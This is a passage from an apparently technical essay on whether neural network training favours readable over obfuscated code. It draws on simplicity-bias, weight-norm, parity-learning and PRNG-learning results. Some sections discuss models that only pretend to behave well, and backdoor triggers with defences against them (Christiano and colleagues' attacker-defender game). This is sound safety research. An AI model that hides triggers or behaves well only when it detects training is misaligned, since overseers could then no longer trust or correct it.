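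That raises the problem of how deep an explanation must go. If it may treat "Obama" as a brute fact, it might also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, and then it would miss a model that is only pretending to behave well. Demanding deeper explanations risks bringing in theories the network never learned. For example, a network may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A procedure that rewards economical explanations might then try to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity. That search could take far more compute than training did, contrary to Christiano's conjecture.

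By 2026 ARC had taken a firmer position. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept without explanation only facts about the data, preferably simple ones. "This model always behaves well" would be a poor candidate for a fact to accept without explanation, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to learn, during training, a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that would help answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might require n further bits of explanation.

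Hilton's general reason for optimism is that a simple mathematical procedure builds networks in small automatic steps, so a similar procedure might build their explanations. He is less sure what form the explanations should take, and thinks ARC has at times committed itself to requirements that are too specific.

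## The kinds of simplicity that neural networks favour

A measure of simplicity supports the argument only if training favours networks that are simple by that measure. Researchers have looked for this bias in small networks, where they can sample weights millions of times or compress the network at every stage of training. They have also proved theorems about the smallest weights that can compute a given function. Most of this work concerns which function a network computes and doesn't settle how the network computes it.

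### Networks with random weights

The best-known experiments use functions that take seven bits and return one. Such a function has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits, its *truth table*, describes it completely. There are 2¹²⁸ of these functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues took a network of ten layers, each 40 neurons wide, drew its weights at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and recorded which function it computed. They repeated this 100 million times.

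Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f. If networks had no preference, every function would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. In fact P(f) varies over about 38 orders of magnitude, and its upper limit falls exponentially as the complexity C(f) of the truth table rises:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·C(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. Since nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of the table, C(f) is a stand-in based on the Lempel-Ziv method of compression. This method reads the table from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each of which is the shortest that has not occurred before. The more pieces there are, the higher the score. A table that alternates between 0 and 1 gives only three pieces however long it is, while a table of coin tosses gives many.

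Even if each simple function is much more likely than each complex one, simple functions aren't necessarily common overall, because there are so few of them. The number of functions with complexity C grows roughly as 2^C. With σ = 1, the probability of each function falls at about the same rate, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

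Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by increasing σ. In networks whose neurons use the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1, large weights lead to a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Some bias remains even at σ = 8, where they estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the average function has a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Complex functions outnumber them so heavily that the network is far more likely to compute a complex one.

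This difference affects how well the networks generalise after training. Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than the chaotic networks with σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic networks usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

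These results are close to what we would expect if training picked at random from all the weight settings that fit the examples. Earlier work that Mingard and colleagues cite found a similar match for many data sets and types of network. The preference for simple functions among random weights therefore seems to carry over to trained networks, at least approximately. This is good evidence for the training premise if M is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the function's truth table.

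### What a truth table leaves out

With that choice of M, networks should avoid many hard functions. Suppose a pseudorandom generator expands a 128-bit seed into the truth table of a function of 20 bits, which has 1,048,576 entries. If the generator's code takes 20,000 bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the table is only slightly more than that. The table's Lempel-Ziv score must still be close to that of a random table, about a million bits, for the same reason that efficient compressors fail on seeded obfuscation.

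If the trend from the experiments continues at this size, with *a* close to 1, random weights compute this function with a probability of at most about 2^(−1,000,000). The universal distribution, which depends on K, gives it a probability of at least about 2^(−20,000). Experiments on seven bits can't distinguish these two preferences, because the table of a seven-bit function has only 128 bits. The code of any known generator is longer than that, so describing the table through a generator doesn't make the description shorter.

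However, a bias against functions that look random doesn't help rule out implementations that are hard to understand. The truth table of a password check is very simple, with a single 1 and 0 everywhere else. The plain check and the hash check have the same table, so they get the same score. P(f) is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute f, readable or not, and the argument from simplicity depends on how that total is split between readable and unreadable settings.

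The earlier argument about free weights suggests that obfuscated settings make up a tiny share, because a large obfuscated circuit leaves fewer weights free to vary. But Mingard and colleagues did not measure this, and functions of seven bits are a poor test of it. A reader can try all 128 inputs, so nobody can hide much in such a function.

### Simple outputs that rarely occur

The formula for P(f) is an upper bound, so it limits how often complex functions occur, but simple functions may be rare too. In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) studied four other systems that turn inputs into patterns, including a program that predicts how RNA molecules fold. Each system produced many patterns that were simple but extremely rare. They cite earlier work that found the same in neural networks.

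Equally simple outcomes can have very different probabilities. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the probability of ten heads in a row is about 35%, while the probability of ten tails in a row is one in ten billion. Likewise, in economic data from the World Bank, series that start below their average and end above it were common because many things grow steadily. Series that stay above average except for one dip in the middle have an equally short description but were about a thousand times rarer.

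Under the universal distribution, a simple output can't be very rare. If the shortest program for x has K(x) bits, random coin tosses produce that program with probability 2^(−K(x)), so x must be at least that likely. The proof requires a machine that can run every program. A more limited system may have no short input that produces x, so the probability of x can be far lower.

To test how much this weakens predictions, Alaskandarani and Dingle took pairs of patterns and guessed that the simpler one was more probable. The guess was right 78% to 82% of the time when the patterns came from random inputs. When the pairs were chosen evenly from all the patterns, the rate fell to 63% in the system they had sampled most thoroughly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

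The earlier estimate of how likely obfuscated programs are may not hold for networks, because it relied on a lower bound that they lack. If random weights almost never produce something that works like an obfuscator, obfuscated versions may be far rarer than their short descriptions suggest. The same could be true of the plain version, because a program that looks simple to a person may be very hard to express in a network's weights. Its short description would then not make training likely to find it.

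### The smallest weights that compute a function

Engineers usually train networks with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours networks whose weights are small overall. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for one kind of network, favouring small weights amounts to favouring short programs.

The theorem concerns *looped* networks, which apply the same layer again and again, adding one position to their working memory each time. They can run any program, given enough steps. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed number δ and stay below a fixed maximum. Let ‖θ‖ₚᵖ be the sum of |w|ᵖ over all weights w. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares, the usual target of weight decay. For the smallest such sum among all networks that compute f,

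min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f.

One half of the proof turns a network into a short program. If N weights are nonzero, each adds at least δᵖ to the norm ‖θ‖ₚᵖ, so N is at most ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ. Neurons without incoming connections do nothing and can be removed, which leaves at most about N neurons. Recording the position of each remaining weight then takes about log₂ N bits, and everything else, including the values of the weights, takes a number of bits proportional to the norm. A program can combine this description with a fixed simulator that runs the network. If K(f) is large, the description must be long, so the norm can't be much smaller than δᵖ · K(f) / log₂ K(f).

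The other half turns a program of n bits into a network with small weights:

1. Encode the program in a square table of weights, each of which is either 0 or δ. About n / log₂ n non-zero weights are enough, because the choice of their positions carries nearly log₂ n bits per weight.
2. Add a small circuit with two pointers, one for the row and one for the column, that reads the table entry by entry into the working memory.
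3. Add a fixed set of weights that simulates a universal computer, which then runs the program.

The second and third steps need few weights compared with the first, so the total matches the lower bound in the limit. A program of a million bits is still far from that limit. The formula gives about 50,000 weights of size δ, but Musat's choice of table size requires about 375,000, because each position then carries fewer than three bits.

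Such a table would look like a random scatter of zeros and δs. Like the compressed programs discussed earlier, it would not be obfuscated, because the network also contains the circuit that unpacks it.

The theorem also has a consequence for weight decay as a whole. If its strength suits the complexity of the task, the best possible network describes the data about as briefly as the best program under the prior 2^(−K) would. But "about as briefly" again refers to a ratio that approaches 1. Since an obfuscator adds only a fixed cost, a network that computes a large enough program could contain one and still satisfy this guarantee. (An exact minimum would leave it out if doing so saved any weight at all.)

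### How the measure depends on the architecture

A looped network can unpack code as it runs, so it could store only the short recipe for an obfuscated program in its weights and write out the full code in its working memory. The full code would not add to the norm, which counts only the weights. However, the recipe would still contain the plain version of the program.

Networks that pass their input once through a fixed series of layers can't do this. Musat cites a theorem that Jacot proved in 2025 for *residual* networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest weight norm such a network needs to approximate a function, and both bounds depend on the size of the smallest circuit that approximates it. The network needs separate gates for every step of an obfuscated program, so a preference for low norms would favour the plain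 version much more strongly.

Shallower networks give yet another measure. In 2025, Mingard and a different group of colleagues related the complexity of two-layer networks with weights of −1, 0 and 1 to the size of an OR of ANDs. The XOR of 100 bits shows how much these measures can differ:

| Type of network | What its smallest norm or size tracks | Value for the XOR of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
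| Looped, with weights of fixed precision | Shortest program | One line of code |
| Residual | Smallest circuit | 99 XOR gates |
| Two layers, with weights −1, 0 and 1 | Shortest OR of ANDs | 2⁹⁹ ANDs, or about 6 × 10²⁹ |

The kind of simplicity that a preference for small weights favours depends on the kind of network. In a two-layer network, this preference even limits what a password check can hide, because the input bits that each AND requires are visible, so the password could be read from them.

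Musat says explicitly that his theorem concerns only global optima. It shows which network has the smallest norm, but not whether gradient descent would find it or come close. That network might also be useless in practice, because K puts no limit on running time. He leaves networks with limited time or memory to future work.

Musat also asks whether *random* weights in looped networks favour short programs, as the experiments on Boolean functions might suggest, and reports a partial negative result. He considers ever larger networks, with each network's weights drawn independently from a single distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, the few connections almost never form a working network, and nearly all networks output nothing. He leaves open whether the first case could still favour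 short programs in some other way.

We also can't fix this by assigning each function a probability that falls exponentially with its smallest norm. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and a penalty based on K / log K grows too slowly to offset that number, so the probabilities would add up to infinity. The best network under weight decay may therefore resemble the most probable program under the Solomonoff prior, even though a typical network does not resemble a typical program.

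### Compressing networks as they train

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) tracked how the complexity of networks changed throughout training on arithmetic with remainders, which random weights and ideal minima don't show. In one task, a network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, training on only a fifth of the 12,769 possible sums. Networks on these tasks often memorise the training examples quickly, do badly on all other sums for a long time, and then suddenly get those right as well. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

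Compressing a network's raw weights with a standard program shows almost nothing about how simple the network is. The compressed size barely changes during training, because most of it is noise from the random starting weights and from training itself. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplify the network before compressing it, going as far as they can without changing its loss by more than a set amount. They round the weights to a coarse grid and replace large tables of weights with products of smaller ones. The compressed result is 30 to 40 times smaller than when the raw weights are compressed directly.

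Measured this way, complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell when they began to generalise. The fall happened only with *regularisation*, which here means weight decay or a stronger combination of penalties. Without it, the networks memorised the examples, stayed complex and never learned the general rule. So in these tasks gradient descent found the simpler solution only when the training procedure favoured it. The Boolean networks seem to have found simple functions without regularisation, perhaps because their random weights already often produced such functions.

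DeMoss and colleagues argue that weight norm alone doesn't explain the change. Weight decay keeps weights small, but a network can still store information in their fine details. Their method therefore adds noise to the weights during training, which destroys these details, and penalises weight matrices that need many independent components to describe. It produced the most compressible networks of the methods they tried.

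Their measure is more informative about obfuscation than a truth table because it depends on the weights. A network full of obfuscated code would probably resist this kind of simplification, since small changes to the code would break it. A low compressed size is therefore some evidence that a network contains no large obfuscated part, but it can't rule out a small one. The measure also ignores any behaviour that doesn't affect the loss on the data, so the simplification could remove a network's special response to one secret input without anyone noticing. The networks in these experiments also had only one or two layers, and their training gave no incentive for obfuscation.

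### Program length and number of parameters

The results so far support two ideas of a simple network. Carlsmith separates them in *Simplicity arguments*, while discussing whether training might produce an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' goals. *Re-writing simplicity* depends on how long the network's algorithm would be if written in a language such as Python. *Parameter simplicity* depends on how many of its weights the network uses to carry out the algorithm.

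Re-writing simplicity resembles Kolmogorov complexity and has the same problems with the choice of language and with obfuscated programs. Carlsmith mostly prefers parameter simplicity, since weights are a limited resource in training. An algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other tasks, so the network can score better overall. By this measure, an obfuscated program that takes up many weights is complex, and there is training pressure against it.

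The strength of that reason depends on how many weights the obfuscation uses. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for concepts such as honesty. If a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average. A goal that avoided representing one of them would save at most about a millionth of the network's capacity. In practice it would save even less, because the network needs the concept anyway to model the world, and the goal only has to refer to it. If it takes 50 bits to refer to one of 2⁵⁰ concepts and a parameter stores one bit, the saving is at most 50 parameters.

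Similarly, removing a small obfuscated component, such as the hash in a password check, would free so little of a large network's capacity that it might not affect training. But obfuscating the whole network with any current general-purpose method would take vastly more capacity than the network has, so parameter simplicity would rule it out.

Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. That would again make the training premise true by definition, so simplicity has to be measured another way, such as by program length or the number of weights.

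### Deep learning as a search for short programs

Some researchers go further and suggest that deep learning works *because* it searches for short programs that explain the data. On this view, gradient descent tends to arrive at the kind of solution such a search would find, without trying out programs one by one. If they are right, the training premise would hold for something close to program length.

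Their best example is again addition with remainders. Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that had learned the task and found a recognisable algorithm. The network places each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers a and b means adding their angles. It then scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k. When c is the correct remainder, every term equals 1. For other values of c the terms partly cancel, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The network had stored the training examples earlier and fit them equally well then, so something other than accuracy on the examples must have favoured the algorithm.

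Larger networks provide some support too. In a network that recognises objects in photographs, Olah and colleagues traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which combined detectors for simpler shapes. The network reused many of these detectors to recognise other objects, as a programmer reuses subroutines.

There are good reasons to doubt that training favours short programs. Complete explanations like the one for addition are rare, and they come mostly from small, heavily regularised networks. A large network can also memorise randomly assigned labels, so it can fit data that no short program fits. Nobody has explained how gradient descent, which changes weights by small amounts, could search efficiently among programs, where changing a single instruction can completely change what the program does. It is also unclear where in the space of weights one program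 ends and another begins.

Supporters reply that the programs may be there even if nobody can read them yet. In one study, researchers applied the methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor running video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and recorded the effects, but learned little about how the chip ran those programs. Neural networks might be just as orderly at a level that current tools miss.

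That reply defends program search by dropping the requirement that a program be readable. Supporters of program search usually count something as a program if it consists of simple steps that each use only a few inputs. Obfuscated circuits and Goldreich's function both consist of such steps, so even strong evidence that networks learn programs in this sense would not show that people could understand them.

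## What gradient descent can and cannot learn

The argument from simplicity could define simplicity by what gradient descent can find instead of by program length. On this reading of M, a function is simple if an efficient training procedure can learn it from examples. The training premise then holds almost by definition, as it did for models that training can reach, so the argument's success depends on the obfuscation premise. Cryptographic proofs support that premise for many hard functions, but they offer much less support for hard implementations of easy functions.

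### A short program that nobody can learn from examples

A *pseudorandom function* F_k uses a short secret key k to turn an input x into a bit. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but someone who sees only inputs and outputs has no efficient way to tell it from a table of random coin tosses. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function. The key and the code are short and the program runs fast, so both K and K^t are low.

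However, no efficient procedure can learn this program from examples. Suppose an efficient learner could study a million examples of F_k and then predict the output on new inputs with 60% accuracy. We could turn it into a test for randomness by training it on an unknown function and checking its predictions on 10,000 new inputs. If the function is a table of coin tosses, the learner gets about 5,000 right, give or take 50, because the new outputs are independent of the ones it has seen. If the function is F_k, it gets about 6,000 right. By definition, no efficient test can tell the two apart, so no such learner exists. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it covers every type of network and every feasible training method.

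The proof requires the key to be random and unknown to the learner. A fixed public function, such as the H in the password check, has no key, and a learner could have the code for H built in.

### Parity on a hidden subset of bits

Gradient descent also fails on some functions that other methods learn easily. One such function is the *parity* of a subset S of the d input bits, which is 1 if an even number of the bits in S are 1, and −1 otherwise. Gaussian elimination finds S from slightly more than d examples.

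Let h(x) be the correct label and p(x) the network's output, and let training minimise the average of ½(p(x) − h(x))² over all inputs. For any weight w, let g(x) be the rate at which p(x) changes with w. The slope that gradient descent follows is then

E[p(x)·g(x)] − E[h(x)·g(x)].

The first term is the same for every S, so all the information about the hidden subset is in the second term, the correlation between the labels and g.

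Take d = 3, and suppose that one neuron outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) and that w is the weight with which this output enters the final sum. Then g(x) is the neuron's output. It is 1 for the three inputs with two 1s, 2 for the input 111, and 0 for the other four. If S consists of the first two bits, the labels of 110, 101, 011 and 111 are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the correlation is (1 − 1 − 1 + 2)/8 = 1/8. The other subsets work the same way:

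| Hidden subset | Correlation with g | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5/8 | 25/64 |
| Any single bit (three subsets) | −3/8 | 9/64 |
| Any two bits (three subsets) | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| All three bits | 1/8 | 1/64 |

The squares for all eight subsets add up to 56/64, or 7/8, which is also the average of g² over the eight inputs. The two are equal for every g, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. They therefore behave like perpendicular directions, and Pythagoras's theorem fixes the sum of the squares. With d bits, this total is divided among 2^d subsets, so the average square is only E[g²]/2^d.

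*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a general version. If the target is drawn at random from N uncorrelated functions, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/N, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights.

For d = 30, a typical correlation is about 1/33,000 of the size of g. Estimating an average that precisely takes about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs. For d = 100, the ratio is about 10⁻¹⁵, which rounding in single-precision arithmetic would erase. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer wide enough to represent every parity. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

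The parity of a small subset of bits is easier to learn because there are fewer small subsets. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, but about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) shows that many kinds of network learn the parity of k bits out of n in a number of steps that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k. The error hardly moves for a long time and then drops abruptly, but before the drop the gradient is already gradually strengthening the weights on the right bits.

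Ranking these functions by how hard they are to learn with gradient descent therefore gives a quite different order from ranking them by Kolmogorov complexity. The parity of all n bits has one of the shortest descriptions in the family, since there is no subset to list. Yet *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that networks with one hidden layer cannot learn any fixed parity above some minimum size, including this one, when trained by gradient descent with small perturbations. Earlier theorems showed only that each method fails on some parity. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a different architecture, a suitable LSTM (which reads its input piece by piece and keeps a memory), can learn the full parity.

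A parity is also about as readable as a program can be, since a list of the bits in S explains it completely. So a function that gradient descent can't learn may still have code that is easy to understand.

Another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows that learning depends heavily on what the examples contain. Each input was a set of k small pictures of slanted lines, and the label was the parity of the lines' directions. Networks trained on this label alone learned more slowly as k grew, and eventually made no visible progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that also received the direction of each line learned much faster, and the researchers trained them for only 2,500 steps. The limits on learning therefore apply to examples that show only an input and a final answer. A network might well learn to compute a hash function from data that included every intermediate step.

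### Small networks that no efficient method can learn

A small network can compute a function that is hard to learn. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) derives this from local generators of Goldreich's type, in which each output bit applies a small predicate P to a few bits of a secret seed x. The paper treats each output bit as a labelled example. The input is the list of seed positions that the bit depends on, the label is the bit's value, and the seed is the hidden rule that the learner has to discover.

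If the labels really come from a seed, a small network can compute them. Daniely and Vardi write each position as a block of n bits with a 0 at that position and 1s everywhere else. If the seed is 1010, the network can check that the seed has a 1 at the named position by taking the AND of the second and fourth bits of the block, where the seed has 0s. Position 3 gives the block 1101, whose second and fourth bits are both 1, so the check passes. Position 2 gives 1011, so the check fails. An AND of such checks recognises one setting of P's inputs, and an OR of these ANDs over all the settings for which P is 1 gives the label. The five-input predicate from earlier needs 16 of these ANDs. A network with one hidden layer can use one neuron for each AND and add up the results, since at most one AND is true at a time.

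Suppose that an efficient algorithm could learn all networks of this kind. To tell whether a string came from the generator or from coin tosses, someone could run the algorithm on some of the bits and test its predictions on the rest. The error would be low if the string came from the generator and about half if it came from coin tosses. The algorithm would therefore break the generator, whether it returned a network or some other kind of program.

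The networks must be larger if the learner may use more examples, because the generator then needs more output bits, which requires a predicate with more inputs and so more neurons. Ruling out every polynomial-time learner requires the number of hidden neurons to grow with the number of inputs n, though it can grow arbitrarily slowly. For a fixed number q of hidden neurons, Daniely and Vardi show that learning takes time at least proportional to n^(βq) for some constant β, under a stronger assumption about one particular predicate. If a conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett is right, β can be 1/21. Learning a network with 210 hidden neurons and 1,000 inputs would then take at least about 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constant factors.

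These results allow the data to follow an unusual distribution, but Daniely and Vardi also prove hardness when the inputs are fair coin tosses or come from a bell curve. For any fixed ε above 0, no efficient algorithm learns all networks with two hidden layers and n^ε hidden neurons on these inputs.

Their main assumption is that for every exponent s, some local predicate with random wiring produces, from n random input bits, n^s output bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random with an advantage above one third. This is weaker than what cryptographers usually require, and because the wiring is random, Hair and Sahai's attack doesn't undermine it. The theorems concern the hardest weights, so most small networks could still be easy to learn. Daniely and Vardi addressed this possibility in 2020 for weights drawn from some natural distributions, using a different assumption.

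The target networks are simple in both size and description length, which is little more than the n bits of the seed, but a learner who has only examples still can't find them.

### A network built to learn anything learnable

Whether gradient descent fails to learn parity depends on the training setup. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) compare two versions of the method. Full gradient descent averages the gradient over all possible examples before each step, while stochastic gradient descent, in the form they study, uses a single example per step.

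The averaging version of gradient descent fails to learn parities from any starting weights. If each step adds random noise with variance at least 2^(−n/10), a network of polynomial size can't beat chance by more than 2^(−n/10), even with nearly 2^(n/10) steps. Noise that small wouldn't stop Gaussian elimination, but it is enough to drown out the signal that remains after averaging.

Stochastic gradient descent can learn far more. Abbe and Sandon prove that if some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then stochastic gradient descent can learn it about as accurately on some network of polynomial size. The network and its starting weights are carefully designed so that training emulates the algorithm, storing its working memory in weights that the training steps rewrite. A network of this kind could carry out Gaussian elimination and so learn parities. A single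 network can even learn any problem that some algorithm solves within a fixed polynomial limit on time and examples, and it tolerates a little noise.

So the claim that gradient descent can't learn parity assumes ordinary architectures, ordinary starting weights or large batches of examples. The result for pseudorandom functions doesn't need these assumptions, because Abbe and Sandon's network learns only what some efficient algorithm can learn, and no efficient algorithm can learn pseudorandom functions.

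The emulation also means that stochastic gradient descent could in principle produce obfuscated code. An algorithm that learned a readable rule, ran an obfuscator on it and erased the original would still be an efficient learning algorithm, so someone could design starting weights that make gradient descent imitate it. A general proof that gradient descent never produces obfuscated code therefore looks out of reach. Any such proof would have to use some property of realistic networks, such as their random starting weights, which are very unlikely to contain an obfuscator.

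### Transformers and weak random number generators

Many everyday random number generators pass statistical tests without being secure, so theory doesn't forbid a network from learning them. The simplest is the *linear congruential generator*, which computes

next number = (a × current number + c) mod m.

A linear congruential generator produces each number by multiplying the previous one by a, adding c and taking the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, .... In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to continue such sequences for values of a and c that never occurred in training. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) later extended this work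 to permuted congruential generators, which keep the number as a hidden state and output only part of it, after shifting, XORing and rotating its bits.

| Generator | Largest modulus m learned | Outputs the network must see first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, same m as in training | 2³² | Grows roughly as m^0.25 |
| Linear, new m | 2¹⁶ | Grows as m^0.24 to m^0.33, for 60% accuracy |
| Permuted | 2²² | About ½√m, for 90% accuracy |

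The networks predicted the permuted generators better than the generators' design might suggest. A network trained on one variant with a 16-bit state and 8-bit outputs was nearly perfect after 128 outputs. A single network could also learn several variants together, though it needed more outputs to identify which variant had produced them. When a simpler generator output only the top bit of its 16-bit state, the network still predicted the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time.

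The size of the generator was a bigger obstacle. At m = 2²⁰, training from random weights stayed stuck for the full 75,000 steps, with an accuracy of about 4% at the 640th output. Tao and Barkeshli solved this by starting from a network that had already learned m = 2¹⁸ and mixing in a small share of sequences from the smaller generator early in training. The network had learned a useful way to represent numbers on the smaller problem, and this carried over to the larger one. With this kind of help, they reached m = 2²², the largest size they report.

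NumPy, a standard library for scientific computing, uses a permuted generator with m = 2¹²⁸ by default. If the trend for permuted generators continued that far, a network would need about 2⁶³ outputs, or 9 billion billion, before its predictions became reliable. Human cryptanalysts have needed far fewer at this size. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that recovers the hidden state from 64 outputs with up to 20,000 hours of processor time, though the attacker must know the multiplier a in advance. Failure to learn a function by gradient descent is therefore poor evidence that the function is hard, as the language models' failure on Rule 30 also suggested. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work.

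Tao and colleagues also examined what training on the linear generators had produced. When m is a power of two, the lowest bit of the sequence repeats every two steps, the lowest two bits every four steps, and so on. In the example above, 1 and 9 are eight steps apart and share their lowest three bits. They found that a one-layer network for m = 2048 uses this pattern to copy the low bits from an earlier number, going back by the largest power of two available. It works out the high bits from other earlier numbers. When they blocked all but the strongest of the network's links to earlier numbers, it still copied the low bits but could no longer work out the high ones.

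When the modulus m is new, one part of the network estimates it from the largest number so far, and other parts handle remainders for different prime factors. How this network computes the higher digits remains unclear. For the permuted generators, Tao and Barkeshli can describe how the network represents numbers, but they cannot fully explain its algorithm.

### Learning as a defence against hidden triggers

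Learnability can help answer a particular question about a network even if nobody can read its code. Christiano and colleagues study this for backdoors, in a game between an attacker and a defender who both know a class of functions, such as all circuits below a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
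3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class, which must differ from f at x* but agree with it on all except a tiny fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's complete code. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of f and f*, and nothing would mark either one as the original.

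If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, an efficient defender can win. The defender labels random inputs with the function it received, trains a copy on them and compares the two on the suspicious input. Suppose f and f* differ on one input in a million, and the learner reaches 1% error from 10,000 examples. The chance that any of those examples is an input where f and f* differ is at most 1%, so the copy almost always imitates f and disagrees with f* at the trigger. Christiano and colleagues repeat the procedure and take a majority vote to make errors rarer.

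This defence doesn't involve reading the code, so obfuscation can't stop it. In the hash check example from the start, a learner trained on random inputs will predict that the program rejects everything. If someone then types in the password and the program accepts, the defender notices that the prediction was wrong, even though nobody could have found the password in the code beforehand.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, there is no efficient defence for polynomial-size circuits. The proof combines an obfuscator with a pseudorandom function because it needs a function that no one can learn. Otherwise, a defender could succeed by learning the function.

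A class of functions can also be defendable without being efficiently learnable. In the random oracle model, Christiano and colleagues construct a class that no efficient algorithm can learn but that is trivial to defend. Any two of its functions differ on about half the inputs, so the attacker has no suitable f* to choose. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions give a similar example without the oracle.

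Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When inputs are random bits, the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one random input in a million to a depth of 30 or more. Two trees that give different outputs at shallow leaves disagree on many inputs, so a change that affects few inputs has to involve a deep leaf. The check takes as long as running the tree once and needs no examples, which makes it faster than any learning algorithm. Nobody seems to know whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples.

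Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses the structure of the code in this way. They would prefer such a defence for their main concern, an AI system that behaves well only while it detects signs of training. A defence by learning trains a new model to check the old one, using the same kind of training that produced the problem. The trigger would also come from the training process rather than from chance. But they have few examples of mechanistic defences, and even for formulas built from AND and OR gates, looking for unusual activity at single gates can miss a trigger until someone rewrites the formula.

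### Easy functions and unreadable code

Learnability from examples depends only on the function a program computes, so, like the compressed size of a truth table, it can't distinguish an obfuscated program from its plain version. With learnability as M, the obfuscation premise holds for pseudorandom functions and others like them, but fails for every hard-to-understand implementation of an easy-to-learn function.

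The parts of an obfuscated program can be hard for gradient descent to learn. To learn the hash check, a network would have to learn H while learning which passwords to accept. The labels contain no information about H, and half of a hash function doesn't improve any prediction. Gradient descent follows immediate improvements, so nothing would lead it to learn the rest. The experiment with slanted lines also suggests that a part that helps only in combination with the others is hard to learn from the final answer alone.

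This is probably the best learnability argument for doubting that training produces the kind of code an obfuscator writes. The argument is informal, and Abbe and Sandon's construction shows that it can't hold for every set of starting weights. It also assumes that unreadable code needs large parts that are useless until complete, but a network could become just as hard to read through thousands of small changes that each reduced the error a little.

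The experiments with generators can't yet show which of these possibilities is right. Tao and colleagues could partly work out what their networks had learned about linear generators, but they knew what to look for because they already knew the formula behind the data and the repeating pattern of its bits. For most of what a large language model learns, nobody knows such a formula in advance.
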